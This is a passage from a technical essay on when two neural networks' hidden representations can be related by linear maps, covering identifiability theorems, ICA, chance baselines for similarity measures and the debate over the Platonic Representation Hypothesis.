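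The hidden layer in such a network must keep the directions of the input that matter for the task, but it can apply any invertible linear change to them. With enough hidden units, it can also carry irrelevant directions of the input in almost any form, as long as the output matrix can cancel them. Braun and colleagues used this freedom on a task in which a network learns the positions of items in a hierarchy, constructing a solution whose hidden vectors form the outline of an elephant. It solves the task as well as any other solution.

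Two solutions that contain only the relevant directions are still linear transformations of each other, however different their geometry. The linear map fails when model 2 contains irrelevant directions that model 1 doesn't, because no map from model 1 can recover them.

Better generalization and robustness to input noise don't remove this freedom, because both depend only on the function the network computes, W₂W₁, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. Robustness to noise in the weights does depend on which pair is chosen. In the earlier example, y = a·b·x with ab = 6, suppose we add independent noise of variance σ² to a and b. If x has a variance of 1, the expected squared error rises by about σ²(a² + b²). This is 37σ² for the weights 1 and 6, and 13σ² for 2 and 3. It is lowest, at 12σ², when both weights are √6 or both are −√6, so minimizing the error leaves only the sign undetermined.

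With matrices, too, noise in W₂ does more damage when the hidden vectors are long, and noise in W₁ does more damage when W₂ is large. Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions most robust to weight noise minimize the sum of the squared sizes of the hidden vectors and W₂. These solutions have no irrelevant directions, and their hidden representations are unique up to rotations and reflections. Weight decay, which penalizes the squared size of both weight matrices, also leaves only rotations and reflections undetermined, but the resulting geometry differs unless the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

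They then compared hidden layers by linear regression, as interpretability researchers do. R-squared depended mainly on the kinds of solution being compared and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function. A hidden layer that carries irrelevant directions could accurately predict the hidden layer of a network that computes a different function. A minimal hidden layer predicted an unrestricted one poorly, even when both networks computed the same function. Every hidden layer in these networks is a linear function of the input, so if one of them retains the whole input, a linear map can produce any other from it.

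Nonlinear networks have similar freedom. In a ReLU network trained on MNIST, Braun and colleagues changed the hidden activations for 1,024 images until together they formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label of any training image. Keeping the labels the same is a weaker requirement than keeping the probabilities the same, but some changes leave the function exactly the same, such as adding neurons that don't affect the output or splitting a neuron into two copies, each with half the outgoing weight. With noise in the weights, networks with these additions lost accuracy faster than the originals, though the copies partly averaged out the noise.

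These experiments compare networks that the researchers constructed, so they don't show how strongly ordinary training selects for robust weights. Braun and colleagues point out that gradient descent is thought to favour solutions with small weights, especially in large networks. If it does, this could explain why separately trained networks often have hidden layers that match up to a rotation.

### When to expect a map between hidden layers

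The simplest reason to expect a linear map between two models' hidden layers is that the models share a starting point. Sweeney found that models fine-tuned from the same base kept 96–100% of their coordinates in place, so even the identity map is a reasonable first guess. For separately trained models, we can also expect a linear map between layers near the output if the models' predictions agree closely enough and the few remaining layers are nearly linear. Near the input, both hidden layers may be almost linear functions of the same token vectors, in which case a linear map can relate them even if the models have learned nothing similar.

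None of these identifiability results applies to the middle layers of two separately trained language models, and nobody has shown that their later layers distort distances little enough for the theorem by Nelson and colleagues to apply. A good linear fit between middle layers on held-out inputs is therefore an empirical finding, and it is more informative than the same fit at the last layer. It suggests that the data, the architecture or the training process favoured similar representations in both models, but does not show which.

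One can fit both a rotation and an unrestricted linear map between two models' hidden layers, then compare the fits on held-out inputs. If the rotation fits almost as well, the models also agree on how far the representation stretches in each direction, as one would expect if training had pushed both toward small weights. If neither map fits well, the result is harder to interpret, because two models with the same outputs can have hidden layers that no linear map connects.

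## From a shared linear space to shared variables

As in the white-square example, a good linear map can relate two representations to each other without relating either to the variables that generated the data.

The reverse also holds, as it did for the two LeJEPA encoders. If two representations are both invertible linear transformations of the same variables, they are linear transformations of each other. So if two models of equal width have no good linear map between them, at least one does not represent the variables linearly. A good map is not enough to determine whether both models represent the variables linearly, and every theorem that does determine this adds an assumption about where the data came from.

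### The rotation problem

Suppose that position p and size s are independent standard Gaussian variables. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(p² + s²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating or reflecting the plane doesn't change it. The variables u = (p + s)/√2 and v = (p − s)/√2 are therefore also independent standard Gaussians. A program that starts from u and v, computes p and s, and then draws the square produces exactly the same distribution of pictures as one that starts from p and s, so we can't tell from any number of pictures which pair the program started from.

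If the relation between variables and pictures may be nonlinear, other distributions have the same problem. Let position p and size s be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and suppose a picture has p = 0.84 and s = 0.5. Replacing each number with the standard Gaussian value at the same percentile gives 1 and 0. Rotating by 45 degrees gives 0.71 and 0.71, and converting back to percentiles gives 0.76 and 0.76. The two new variables are again independent and uniform, but each depends nonlinearly on both position and size.

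Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that recovering independent variables from an unknown nonlinear mixture is impossible without further information, according to the history in Chen, Horwood and colleagues (2023), *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations*. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues applied this result to deep learning, where many researchers were training networks to produce "disentangled" representations, with one independent variable per coordinate. They concluded that a dataset can have many such representations that look equally valid.

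One solution is to observe something else along with each input, such as the time of recording or a class label. In 2020, Khemakhem and colleagues used such auxiliary variables to obtain identifiable versions of variational autoencoders, a common kind of generative model. For example, suppose that p and s both have a variance of 1 in the morning, but that in the afternoon the variance of p is 4 while that of s is still 1. The rotated variables u and v are uncorrelated in the morning. In the afternoon their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are not independent, whereas p and s are independent at both times.

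### Treating the world as the second model

The last-layer theorem is about two sets of predictions in softmax form, only one of which has to come from a neural network. If the true label probabilities also have that form, with the true variables as the embedding, then a classifier that predicts those probabilities correctly must have learned a linear transformation of the true variables.

The data model in Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, has this property. The hidden variables form a vector z of length 1 in d dimensions, and each class c has its own unit vector v_c. Within a class, z clusters around v_c with a density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), where a larger κ means a tighter cluster. This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a round Gaussian on the surface of a sphere. An unknown one-to-one function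 then turns z into the picture x. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

p(c | x) = exp(κ v_c·z) / Σ exp(κ v_c′·z),

where the sum runs over all classes c′. This is a softmax with z as the embedding and κv_c as the unembeddings. If the differences between the class vectors span the space, a classifier of width d that minimizes cross-entropy must therefore have f(x) = Az for some invertible matrix A.

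The crucial assumption is that the log-odds between classes are linear in the true variables. The classifier recovers whichever variables have this property. If the log-odds were linear in the amounts of white on the left and right, it would recover those and not position and size. Reizinger and colleagues give the pose of an object as a variable that doesn't fit, because rotations in space don't have the geometry of the sphere they assume. A classifier with K classes can also recover at most K − 1 variables. A ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet has a last layer of width 2,048, so the theorem can't apply to the whole layer.

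In simulations that matched the assumptions and had 100 classes, linear regression from the trained classifier's embedding recovered 5 hidden variables with an R-squared of 99.8%. The R-squared fell to 97.2% with 10 variables and 82.1% with 20. With 5 variables but clusters five times as concentrated, it was 65.5%.

Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks to name the object in simple pictures with known variables. On dSprites, a set of white shapes on a black background, a linear readout from the trained networks predicted the shape's size with a correlation of at least 0.92, compared with 0.62 from the raw pixels. For horizontal position, the correlation was at least 0.97, against 0.92 from the pixels. The theorem doesn't explain the position result, because dSprites has only three shapes, so the labels determine at most two directions, and knowing where a shape is doesn't help to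 name it. Position probably survives because training doesn't push the network to remove it. On photographs from ImageNet, linear readouts did better than chance at predicting most of the properties that people had annotated, which is a much weaker result than recovering the variables up to a linear map.

### Pairs of related inputs

Contrastive training teaches a network to pick out each input's partner from among unrelated inputs, as in the earlier experiment with matching image patches. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the hidden variables z are spread evenly over a sphere and that the partner's variables z̃ cluster around z with a density proportional to exp(κ z·z̃). Under these assumptions, a network that minimizes the loss with an unlimited number of unrelated inputs recovers z up to a rotation or reflection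 and a constant scale.

This conclusion is stronger than the one for labels because the same network computes both vectors in the dot product. The model reproduces the true probabilities only if f(x)·f(x̃) is a constant multiple of z·z̃ for every pair. A map that stretched one direction more than another would scale some of these dot products by a different factor than others, so only rotations and reflections remain possible.

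The least plausible assumption for photographs is that partners differ equally in every direction. Two crops of a photograph differ a lot in where things are, but hardly at all in what kind of animal they show. Nelson and colleagues point out that nobody can check this assumption without already knowing the true variables. Zimmermann and colleagues consider an exact match on real data unlikely, but their simulations with ten hidden variables suggest that the match may not need to be exact. R-squared was 99.4% when the assumptions held and above 98% for a range of distributions that violated them. It dropped sharply only when the whole dataset was more concentrated than the partners of a single input, which makes partners hard to tell from unrelated inputs.

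The same simulations show how much the rotation problem matters. In one setting, partners differed by Gaussian noise, and the loss used the ordinary squared distance between representations. Linear regression recovered the variables with an R-squared of 99.6%. But when Zimmermann and colleagues matched each learned coordinate with one true variable, the average correlation was only 58%, because the coordinates mixed the variables.

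With Laplace noise and a loss based on the sum of absolute differences, the correlation was 98.6%. Laplace noise consists mostly of small changes, with occasional large ones. A change of (1, 0) has a sum of 1, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has a sum of 1.41. The distance now depends on the axes, and only swapping axes and flipping their signs preserve it. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that the variables are then identifiable up to order, sign and scale if the loss uses the same distance as the process that generates the pairs, which researchers have to guess for real data.

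### Next-token prediction

For language models, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that discrete concepts, such as topic or sentiment, generate both the text x and the next token y. Once the concepts are fixed, the text gives no further information about the next token. Let c₁, c₂ and so on be all possible combinations of concept values. The conclusion is that, approximately,

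f(x) = A · [log p(c₁ | x), log p(c₂ | x), …] + b.

The embedding is thus a linear function of the log-probabilities of the combinations given the text. A probe for a concept would work because it reads these log-probabilities, and a steering direction would work because it shifts them.

"Up to a linear transformation" is a weaker guarantee here than in the other two theorems. Thirteen yes-or-no concepts have 8,192 combinations, so for a model of width 4,096 the matrix A has twice as many columns as rows and no inverse. The log-probabilities determine the embedding but can't be recovered from it. The problem is smaller if the concepts are independent given the text, because the log-probability of a combination is then a sum with one term per concept.

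The assumptions are also hard to reconcile with a useful representation. The theorem uses a set of reference tokens whose unembedding differences span the space. It requires that for any combination c, log p(c | x, y) changes by at most δ when one reference token replaces another, and the formula becomes accurate as δ goes to zero (together with a second error term). By Bayes' rule,

log p(c | x, y) − log p(c | x, y₀) = log [p(y | c) / p(y₀ | c)] − log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)].

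The first term on the right does not depend on the text, so if the left side is at most δ in size, the second term can vary by at most 2δ from text to text. The second term is the logit difference between the two tokens, and the logit differences for all the reference tokens together determine the embedding. As δ goes to zero, either the embedding becomes the same for every text or the reference tokens' unembedding differences become almost dependent. Liu and colleagues explain that the assumption is about the combinations relevant to a given text. On that reading, the objection applies only to texts that share a relevant combination, which still includes any two texts on the same topic.

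Their experiments on language models give the theorem little support. For 27 concepts, they compared the difference between the representations of two words, such as a singular and its plural, with the direction of a classifier trained on the same kind of pairs. Each classifier aligned with its own concept's difference and not with those of the other concepts. We would expect this even without the theorem, since such a classifier tends to point along the difference it was trained on, and unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are usually close to orthogonal.

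### How independent component analysis finds axes

If one of these theorems applies, a representation is a linear mixture of the true variables, and linear independent component analysis (ICA) can often find those variables. ICA models the representation as h = Bs, where s contains independent variables with mean zero and variance 1, and B is an unknown invertible matrix.

The first step, whitening, rescales h so that every direction has a variance of 1. The covariance matrix of h is Σ = BBᵀ, and whitening multiplies h by Σ^(−1/2). The result is Us with U = Σ^(−1/2)B, and U is a rotation or reflection because

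UUᵀ = Σ^(−1/2) BBᵀ Σ^(−1/2) = I.

Whitening removes all the stretching and leaves only a rotation or reflection to find.

The second step looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates as far from Gaussian as possible. This works because mixtures of independent variables are usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, the same effect that makes the sum of many dice rolls follow a bell curve. Suppose s₁ and s₂ are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and measure closeness to a Gaussian by the average fourth power. For a coordinate at angle θ between the two,

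average of (s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ)⁴ = 1 + sin²(2θ).

A Gaussian with variance 1 has an average fourth power of 3. The mixture's average fourth power is closest to this at 45 degrees, where it is 2, and furthest away at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, where it is 1. At those four angles the coordinate equals s₁, s₂, −s₁ and −s₂. ICA therefore recovers the variables but not their order or signs. If s₁ and s₂ were Gaussian, the average would be 3 at every angle, and ICA could not identify the angles that give s₁ and s₂. Comon proved in 1994 that the method works if at most one of the variables is Gaussian.

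Independence is the more doubtful condition for real data. In photographs of landscapes, distant objects are both smaller and closer to the horizon, so size and height in the picture are correlated. Whitening removes that correlation, so no rotation of the whitened coordinates will match size and height exactly.

ICA can also be useful when nobody knows the true variables. Nelson and colleagues prove that if two representations agree up to a linear map with error ε, then after whitening and ICA they agree up to the order and sign of their coordinates, with error Kε + K′ε². The constants depend on how clearly one rotation scores better than the others on ICA's objective, and on the variance of the weakest direction, because whitening amplifies errors there. The theorem needs no assumption about the world, because both models give ICA the same cloud of points up to a linear map. ICA therefore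 finds the same axes in both, whether or not those axes correspond to anything.

A separate theorem concerns the true variables behind the data. It applies to autoencoders that reconstruct their inputs perfectly, and it requires the true variables to be independent and non-Gaussian. Both the decoder and the true process that turns variables into data must also nearly preserve distances. The true process then takes the place of the second model in the theorem on hidden layers, and ICA recovers the true variables up to order, sign and a small error.

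Their own example shows how demanding this is. Moving a white square one step to the right changes the picture by the same amount wherever the square is. But a larger square has longer edges, so the same step changes more pixels. If size varies as well as position, the process stretches distances more for some pictures than for others. The result also inherits the weak error bound of the hidden-layer theorem.

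### Other ways to fix the axes

Several prediction tasks can be used instead of ICA. Chen, Horwood and colleagues consider tasks whose targets are different weighted sums of the same hidden variables. Their network has one shared representation and a separate linear output for each task. If the network predicts every target correctly, each task gives one linear equation relating the representation to the true variables. With d variables, d tasks with linearly independent weights are enough to recover the variables up to an invertible matrix, by the same argument as for labels.

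To get from a shared linear space to single variables, they assume that the variables play different roles in different tasks. In one task, position might help cause the target and size might be an effect of it, while in another task the roles might be reversed. Once we know the target, position and size are independent in the first task but generally have different variances, as in the afternoon example, so a rotation would make them correlated. Enough such tasks narrow the ambiguity to order and scale, even for Gaussian variables. This requires at least as many independent tasks as variables, and the hidden variables must affect the targets linearly.

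Limiting neurons' activity can also select axes. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) study linear autoencoders in *Convex Efficient Coding*. The hidden neurons' activity must be non-negative, and both activity and weights are kept small. Take two independent variables that are uniform between 0 and 1. If each has its own neuron, the average squared activity adds up to 0.67. If the neurons instead encode the sum and the difference, each divided by √2, the second neuron needs an added constant to stay non-negative, and the total rises to 1.17. Training should favour separate neurons because they need less activity.

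Dorrell and colleagues derive the exact condition for this. Roughly, the data must contain enough combinations of extreme values, such as both variables being near zero at once. The result may be relevant to ReLU neurons, whose activations are never negative, but it gives no reason to expect meaningful coordinates in a transformer's residual stream, whose values can be positive or negative.

### ICA on trained networks

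Nelson and colleagues tested how well ICA aligns pairs of pretrained models, using the same four pairs as for their hidden-layer theorem. Finding the best rotation between two models requires both models' vectors for the same inputs. ICA runs on each model separately, and then only the coordinates and their signs need to be matched. The best rotation aligns the models better than the best reordering of coordinates does, and the researchers define ICA's efficiency as the share of this improvement that ICA achieves.

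| Pair | Error, reordering only | Error, ICA | Error, best rotation | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, two training runs | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 25% |
| Masked autoencoders, timm and original versions | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 59% |
| CheXpert masked autoencoders, small and base | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 38% |
| ResNet-18 classifiers, two training runs | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 40% |

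ICA improved every pair, so these representations share some non-Gaussian structure. But for the language model it achieved only a quarter of the improvement that a rotation could. Many directions may be nearly Gaussian, or whitening may have amplified noise in the weak directions, since the researchers kept every direction. Even the best linear map fits this pair rather poorly, which limits how much ICA can improve it.

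To test whether ICA finds the true variables, they trained ordinary autoencoders on four sets of pictures with known variables, such as the colour, position and size of objects, and applied ICA to the hidden layer. The table shows modularity, which is 1 if each coordinate carries information about only one variable. The β-VAE is a variational autoencoder with an extra penalty that encourages independent coordinates, and QLAE is an autoencoder whose coordinates can take only a few discrete values.

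| Method | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Autoencoder with ICA | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| QLAE | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

On the three sets of computer-generated pictures, ICA raised modularity by 0.23 to 0.42, although the autoencoder had no special training. This is good evidence that the autoencoder already represented the true variables in roughly linear form. On MPI3D, which contains real photographs of a robot arm, ICA made almost no difference. Nelson and colleagues describe the method as state of the art, but their main comparison leaves out models with discrete coordinates, and QLAE scored higher on all four datasets. As is usual in this field, they also chose the training settings using the true variables, which wouldn't be possible for a language model.

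The last experiment used OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. The researchers trained decision trees to distinguish cells with one gene disabled from untreated cells. A decision tree splits on one coordinate at a time, so it benefits if a single coordinate carries the relevant information. Images also differ for technical reasons, such as which plate the cells grew on, so the researchers tested the trees on plates left out of the training data.

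Averaged over six genes, the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.69 for the original representation, 0.72 after whitening and 0.73 after whitening and ICA. As a control, the researchers replaced the ICA rotation with a random one, and the score fell to 0.70. All three whitened versions contain the same information, so the differences between their scores come only from the axes. The gain from ICA was consistent across genes but small, and only 0.004 for PLK1, the gene that was easiest to detect. ICA's axes are therefore more useful for this task than random ones. The experiment can't show whether any ICA axis corresponds to a single biological or technical cause, because nobody knows the full list of causes.

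### Evidence from agreement on axes

Agreement between models is evidence of shared variables only to the extent that it would be surprising without them. A linear map between the last layers of two models that make nearly the same predictions is unsurprising, so it isn't evidence of shared variables. A match between individual coordinates, up to reordering and sign flips, is stronger evidence because equal predictions never force it and it has no continuous parameters to adjust. If two separately trained models match in this way, something other than their predictions must have selected the same axes in both.

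That something could be the structure of the data, but it could also be the training. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so it can favour the same axes in two networks because those axes are more efficient, as in the example with non-negative neurons. The two networks in the white-square example could match neuron by neuron without recovering position and size. Flaws in the data can have the same effect. If every photograph of a ship contains water, two classifiers may share a coordinate for water and use it to recognize ships. Models trained on different data are less likely to share such accidents.

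Sweeney's comparisons of separately pretrained language models showed that their raw coordinates mostly lack this stronger kind of agreement. One can look for better axes with ICA or sparse autoencoders, but matching ICA axes are weaker evidence than matching raw coordinates, because if a linear map already relates the two models, their ICA axes will match whenever the shared cloud of points is clearly non-Gaussian. A match between ICA axes therefore rules out the worst case of the rotation problem and yields a list of candidate variables.

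Testing a candidate requires inputs in which one known variable changes while the others stay fixed. If the same coordinate responds to position alone in both models, and another to size alone, the models share those variables in a sense that no linear fit could establish. Such inputs are easy to make for drawings of squares but scarce for text. Liu and colleagues had word pairs for only 27 concepts, and they note that even people find it hard to write two sentences that differ in just one concept.

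## Chance fits, baselines and models trained on different data

Agreement between two models is evidence of shared structure only if it exceeds the agreement that the same procedure produces for unrelated representations. For a linear map fitted by least squares, one can calculate this baseline by hand.

### How well a linear map fits noise

Suppose we record the representations of n inputs in a model of width p. The target for each input is pure noise, a random number with mean zero and variance σ² that is independent of the input. The n targets form a vector y.

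A linear map without a constant can produce only weighted sums of the representation's p coordinates, each of which is also a list of n numbers. These sums fill a p-dimensional subspace, and least squares picks the point in it closest to y. Noise favours no direction, so each of the n dimensions holds σ² of y's squared length on average. The fit captures p of them:

R² on the fitting data ≈ pσ² / nσ² = p/n.

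A linear map fitted from p dimensions to random noise on n examples has an expected R² of about p/n on those same examples. With 1,000 dimensions and 5,000 examples, that is 0.20. Once p reaches n, the features normally span the whole n-dimensional space, so the map fits any target exactly.

On new data the same map does worse than guessing the mean. Let X be the n-by-p matrix of the representations used for fitting. The fitted weights are w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. The correct weights are zero, so w consists entirely of error, with covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. For a new input h, the prediction w·h is unrelated to the target, so the average squared error is σ² plus the average of (w·h)². Assume that h is Gaussian with unit variance in every direction. The average of (XᵀX)⁻¹ is then the identity matrix divided by n − p − 1, a standard result, and adding up the p coordinates gives pσ²/(n − p − 1) for the average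 of (w·h)². Therefore

R² on new data ≈ 1 − (1 + p/(n − p − 1)) = −p/(n − p − 1).

For 1,000 dimensions and 5,000 examples, this is −1,000/3,999, or about −0.25. The table shows other widths, again with 5,000 examples.

| Width of the source | R² on the fitting data | R² on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | −0.25 |
| 2,500 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 4,000 | 0.80 | −4.00 |

The same noise can hide a real relation. If the best possible map had an R² of 0.20, least squares with 1,000 dimensions and 5,000 examples would get an R² of about 1 − 0.8 × 1.25 = 0 on new data. A score of zero may therefore mean only that there were too few examples. More data or a ridge penalty reduces the problem.

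The number of tokens in a text sample overstates the number of independent examples, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. For instance, 5,000 tokens from 50 texts carry less information than one token from each of 5,000 unrelated texts. A random split of the tokens would also put near-copies in both the data used to fit the map and the data used to test it, so it is safer to split by text.

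### Weak directions and wide layers

A good R-squared on new data can still conceal a complete failure in some directions. Split the target into uncorrelated directions with variances vᵢ, and let R²ᵢ be the score for each direction. The overall score is then a weighted average:

R² = Σ vᵢR²ᵢ / Σ vᵢ.

This is why a map can miss a direction with 1% of the variance and still score 0.99. If a single direction holds 90% of the variance, a map that captures only that direction scores 0.90, even in a space with thousands of dimensions.

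Trained networks agree mostly on their large directions. Kornblith and colleagues compared two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting points. They found that the networks' last pooling layers, which have 64 neurons each, shared a subspace of only about ten dimensions, and noted that this is also the number of classes. Ten classes give nine independent logit differences, so we would expect roughly this number from the last-layer theorem.

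Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) gives every direction the same weight, but it fails in another way when a layer is wide. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same score to any two representations whose width is at least the number of inputs, provided that the vectors in each are linearly independent. With that many dimensions, some invertible matrix turns the first representation exactly into the second, so the measure can't distinguish them, even if one comes from a trained network and the other consists of random numbers.

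The theorem is about the sample rather than the networks. Running more text through a language model usually avoids the problem. It is harder to avoid for convolutional image networks, because some of their layers have more neurons than the training set has images.

### The choice of map

The more freedom a map has, the less its success shows. The table lists four classes of map between two layers of width 1,000.

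| Class of map | Continuous parameters | What the map preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering and sign flips | 0 | The size of each neuron's activation |
| Rotation or reflection | 499,500 | Lengths, angles and distances |
| Invertible matrix | 1,000,000 | Straight lines and parallel directions |
| Any invertible function | No limit | Whether two inputs have different representations |

A rotation has half as many parameters as an unrestricted matrix, but the more important difference is that it preserves distances. With more dimensions than examples, an unrestricted matrix can fit any targets, while a rotation can fit them only if the distances between the inputs already match those between the targets.

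The choice of map should depend on which differences one wants to ignore, so the most restricted map isn't always the right one. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) gives the example of shuffling the pixels of a picture. The shuffle destroys the picture's spatial structure, but it is an orthogonal transformation, so a comparison that allows any orthogonal map can't detect it. Removing a spurious coordinate may do no harm, although it isn't invertible. To test whether two last layers differ by more than their predictions allow, the right class is invertible matrices.

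At the other extreme, if model A gives every input a different representation, some function maps A's representations to anything computable from the input, including model B's representations. Kornblith and colleagues reject mutual information as a measure of similarity for a related reason: it is the same between any two layers of a fully invertible network.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The researcher fits an invertible map from a hidden layer to a new set of coordinates and assigns some of them to a variable of the algorithm. The researcher then runs the network on two inputs, copies those coordinates from one run into the other, maps the result back to the hidden layer and lets the network finish. The score is the share of these swaps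 after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves that task. The proof assumes that there are countably many inputs, that no two inputs share a hidden representation, and that every layer can lead to every output. The network must also have enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

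They then tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences about two people. After a text that introduces Juana and Kristi, for example, the model should complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, even untrained models, which can't do the task, scored 100%. With a rotation, only the fully trained 410-million-parameter model came close to 100%, and its score rose during training roughly in step with its accuracy.

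These scores come from held-out sentences, so testing on new data didn't expose the problem. An untrained network still retains much of the input in its hidden state, and a flexible map can learn the remaining computation. Sutter and colleagues caution that their theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, by a construction that amounts to extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the map can be learned from limited data.

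There is also evidence that networks store some features nonlinearly, and a linear map may miss such a feature even if both models share it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between accuracy and simplicity, and they call this the nonlinear representation dilemma.

### Controls

A claim that two models' representations correspond needs at least four controls:

- **New inputs.** The test texts should contribute nothing to the fit. If the claim covers several kinds of text, the test should too, since the accuracy of the maps by Gorbett and Jana fell when they fitted them on unrelated text.
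- **Shuffled pairs.** One pairs each input's representation in model A with a random input's representation in model B and repeats the whole analysis, including any search for the best layer.
- **Untrained networks.** Two networks can look similar because of their architecture or the inputs alone. Kornblith and colleagues found much less similarity between trained and untrained classifiers than between trained ones.
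- **A more restricted map.** If a rotation fits almost as well as an unrestricted matrix, the models agree on distances too. If only a nonlinear map works, the map itself may be doing the computation.

Passing all four checks rules out chance, but the representations may still match because the models make the same predictions. Comparing models that make different predictions helps rule this out.

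### Models that make different predictions

The last-layer theorem requires both models to assign the same probabilities to the same labels. It does not apply to classifiers trained on different classes, or to an image model and a language model. If a linear map between such models fits well, the fit can't be explained by matching predictions.

Kornblith and colleagues compared classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with others trained on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. The two groups were similar only in their early layers. Early layers of image networks may mostly detect edges and textures, which are useful for any set of photographs.

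*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) makes a much broader claim, that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different modalities (such as images and text) are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The paper gives three reasons to expect this to continue as models grow: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions.

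Their mathematical argument concerns an idealized world made up of discrete events. A contrastive model learns which observations tend to occur close together in time. At its optimum, the dot product of two embeddings is

f(a)·f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)) ] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If beaches and waves occur together 20 times as often as chance would predict, the logarithm is about 3. Suppose that every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. The pictures then have the same probabilities as the descriptions, so an image model and a text model have the same dot products up to a constant. Once both sets of embeddings are centred, a rotation turns one into the other.

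Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and texts don't correspond one to one. A description of a solar eclipse leaves out much of what a viewer sees, and the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to draw. They suggest that the information pictures and texts share limits how similar their representations can become.

Huh and colleagues' main experiment used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair, they found the ten pictures an image model placed closest to the picture and the ten captions a language model placed closest to the caption. The score is the average share of these neighbours that come from the same pairs, and the score expected by chance is about 0.01. Language models that predict text better scored higher, up to 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

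This score measures whether two models give an input the same neighbours, not how well a linear map fits. An invertible matrix can change an input's neighbours by stretching the space, and a smooth nonlinear map that no matrix can undo can leave them unchanged. Agreement on neighbours still suggests that the models share part of their geometry, which equal predictions don't guarantee.

### Width, depth and the number of examples

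Gröger and colleagues tested whether the trend with model size comes from the measures themselves. Larger models are wider, which raises the chance level of centered kernel alignment (CKA). For independent Gaussian vectors of width d with equal variance in every direction, CKA on n inputs is about d/(n + d). This is 0.5 when d = n and 0.89 when d = 8n, the highest ratio in their comparison. Real representations vary mainly along fewer directions, so their chance level is lower. The chance level for shared neighbours depends only on the number of neighbours and inputs.

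Larger models also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores is well above the average.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same order for all its layers, and again record the best score. They repeat this many times and take the score τ that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

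(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the observed score is below τ.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that uses only small distances showed no agreement after calibration. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on how close they are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and regard it as a weaker form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

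Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt even the weaker form. In a collection of 1,024 pairs, ten neighbours are about 1% of the total. If only a few of the pictures show cars, two models can agree on a car's neighbours simply because nothing closer is available. They therefore enlarged the collection to 15 million pairs. The image-text score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and many of the remaining matches in the larger collections were near-duplicates that their filter had missed. Pairs of models from the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. When the researchers kept the neighbourhood at 1% of the growing collection, the image-text score remained stable.

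The comparison with same-modality pairs is convincing evidence that a larger collection doesn't automatically eliminate agreement. But two image models receive the same picture, whereas a short caption may omit the details that distinguish its picture from thousands of similar ones. To test whether this missing detail lowers agreement, Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Longer captions raised the agreement, but the gains stopped at 100–250 words.

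With the long captions, CKA between image and language models reached 83–92% of its level between image models, but the rank correlation between the two models' lists of pairwise distances reached only 51–58% of its corresponding level. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three strongest directions of each representation, the rank correlation was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the weaker ones. So a linear map between such models could have a high R-squared and still fail on most directions.

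Koepke and colleagues conclude that the modalities share coarse categories but organize the details differently. One of their results fits this conclusion less well. Among photographs of the same class, which differ only in details, the rank correlation reached 77–85% of the level between image models, a larger share than for the whole collection.

### The role of captions

Koepke and colleagues also reported that the trend with capability has stalled. They fitted a line to the language models from the original study and used it to predict the scores of newer ones. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the line's predictions were less accurate than using the newer models' average score for every model. On two measures closer to next-token prediction, part of the trend continued.

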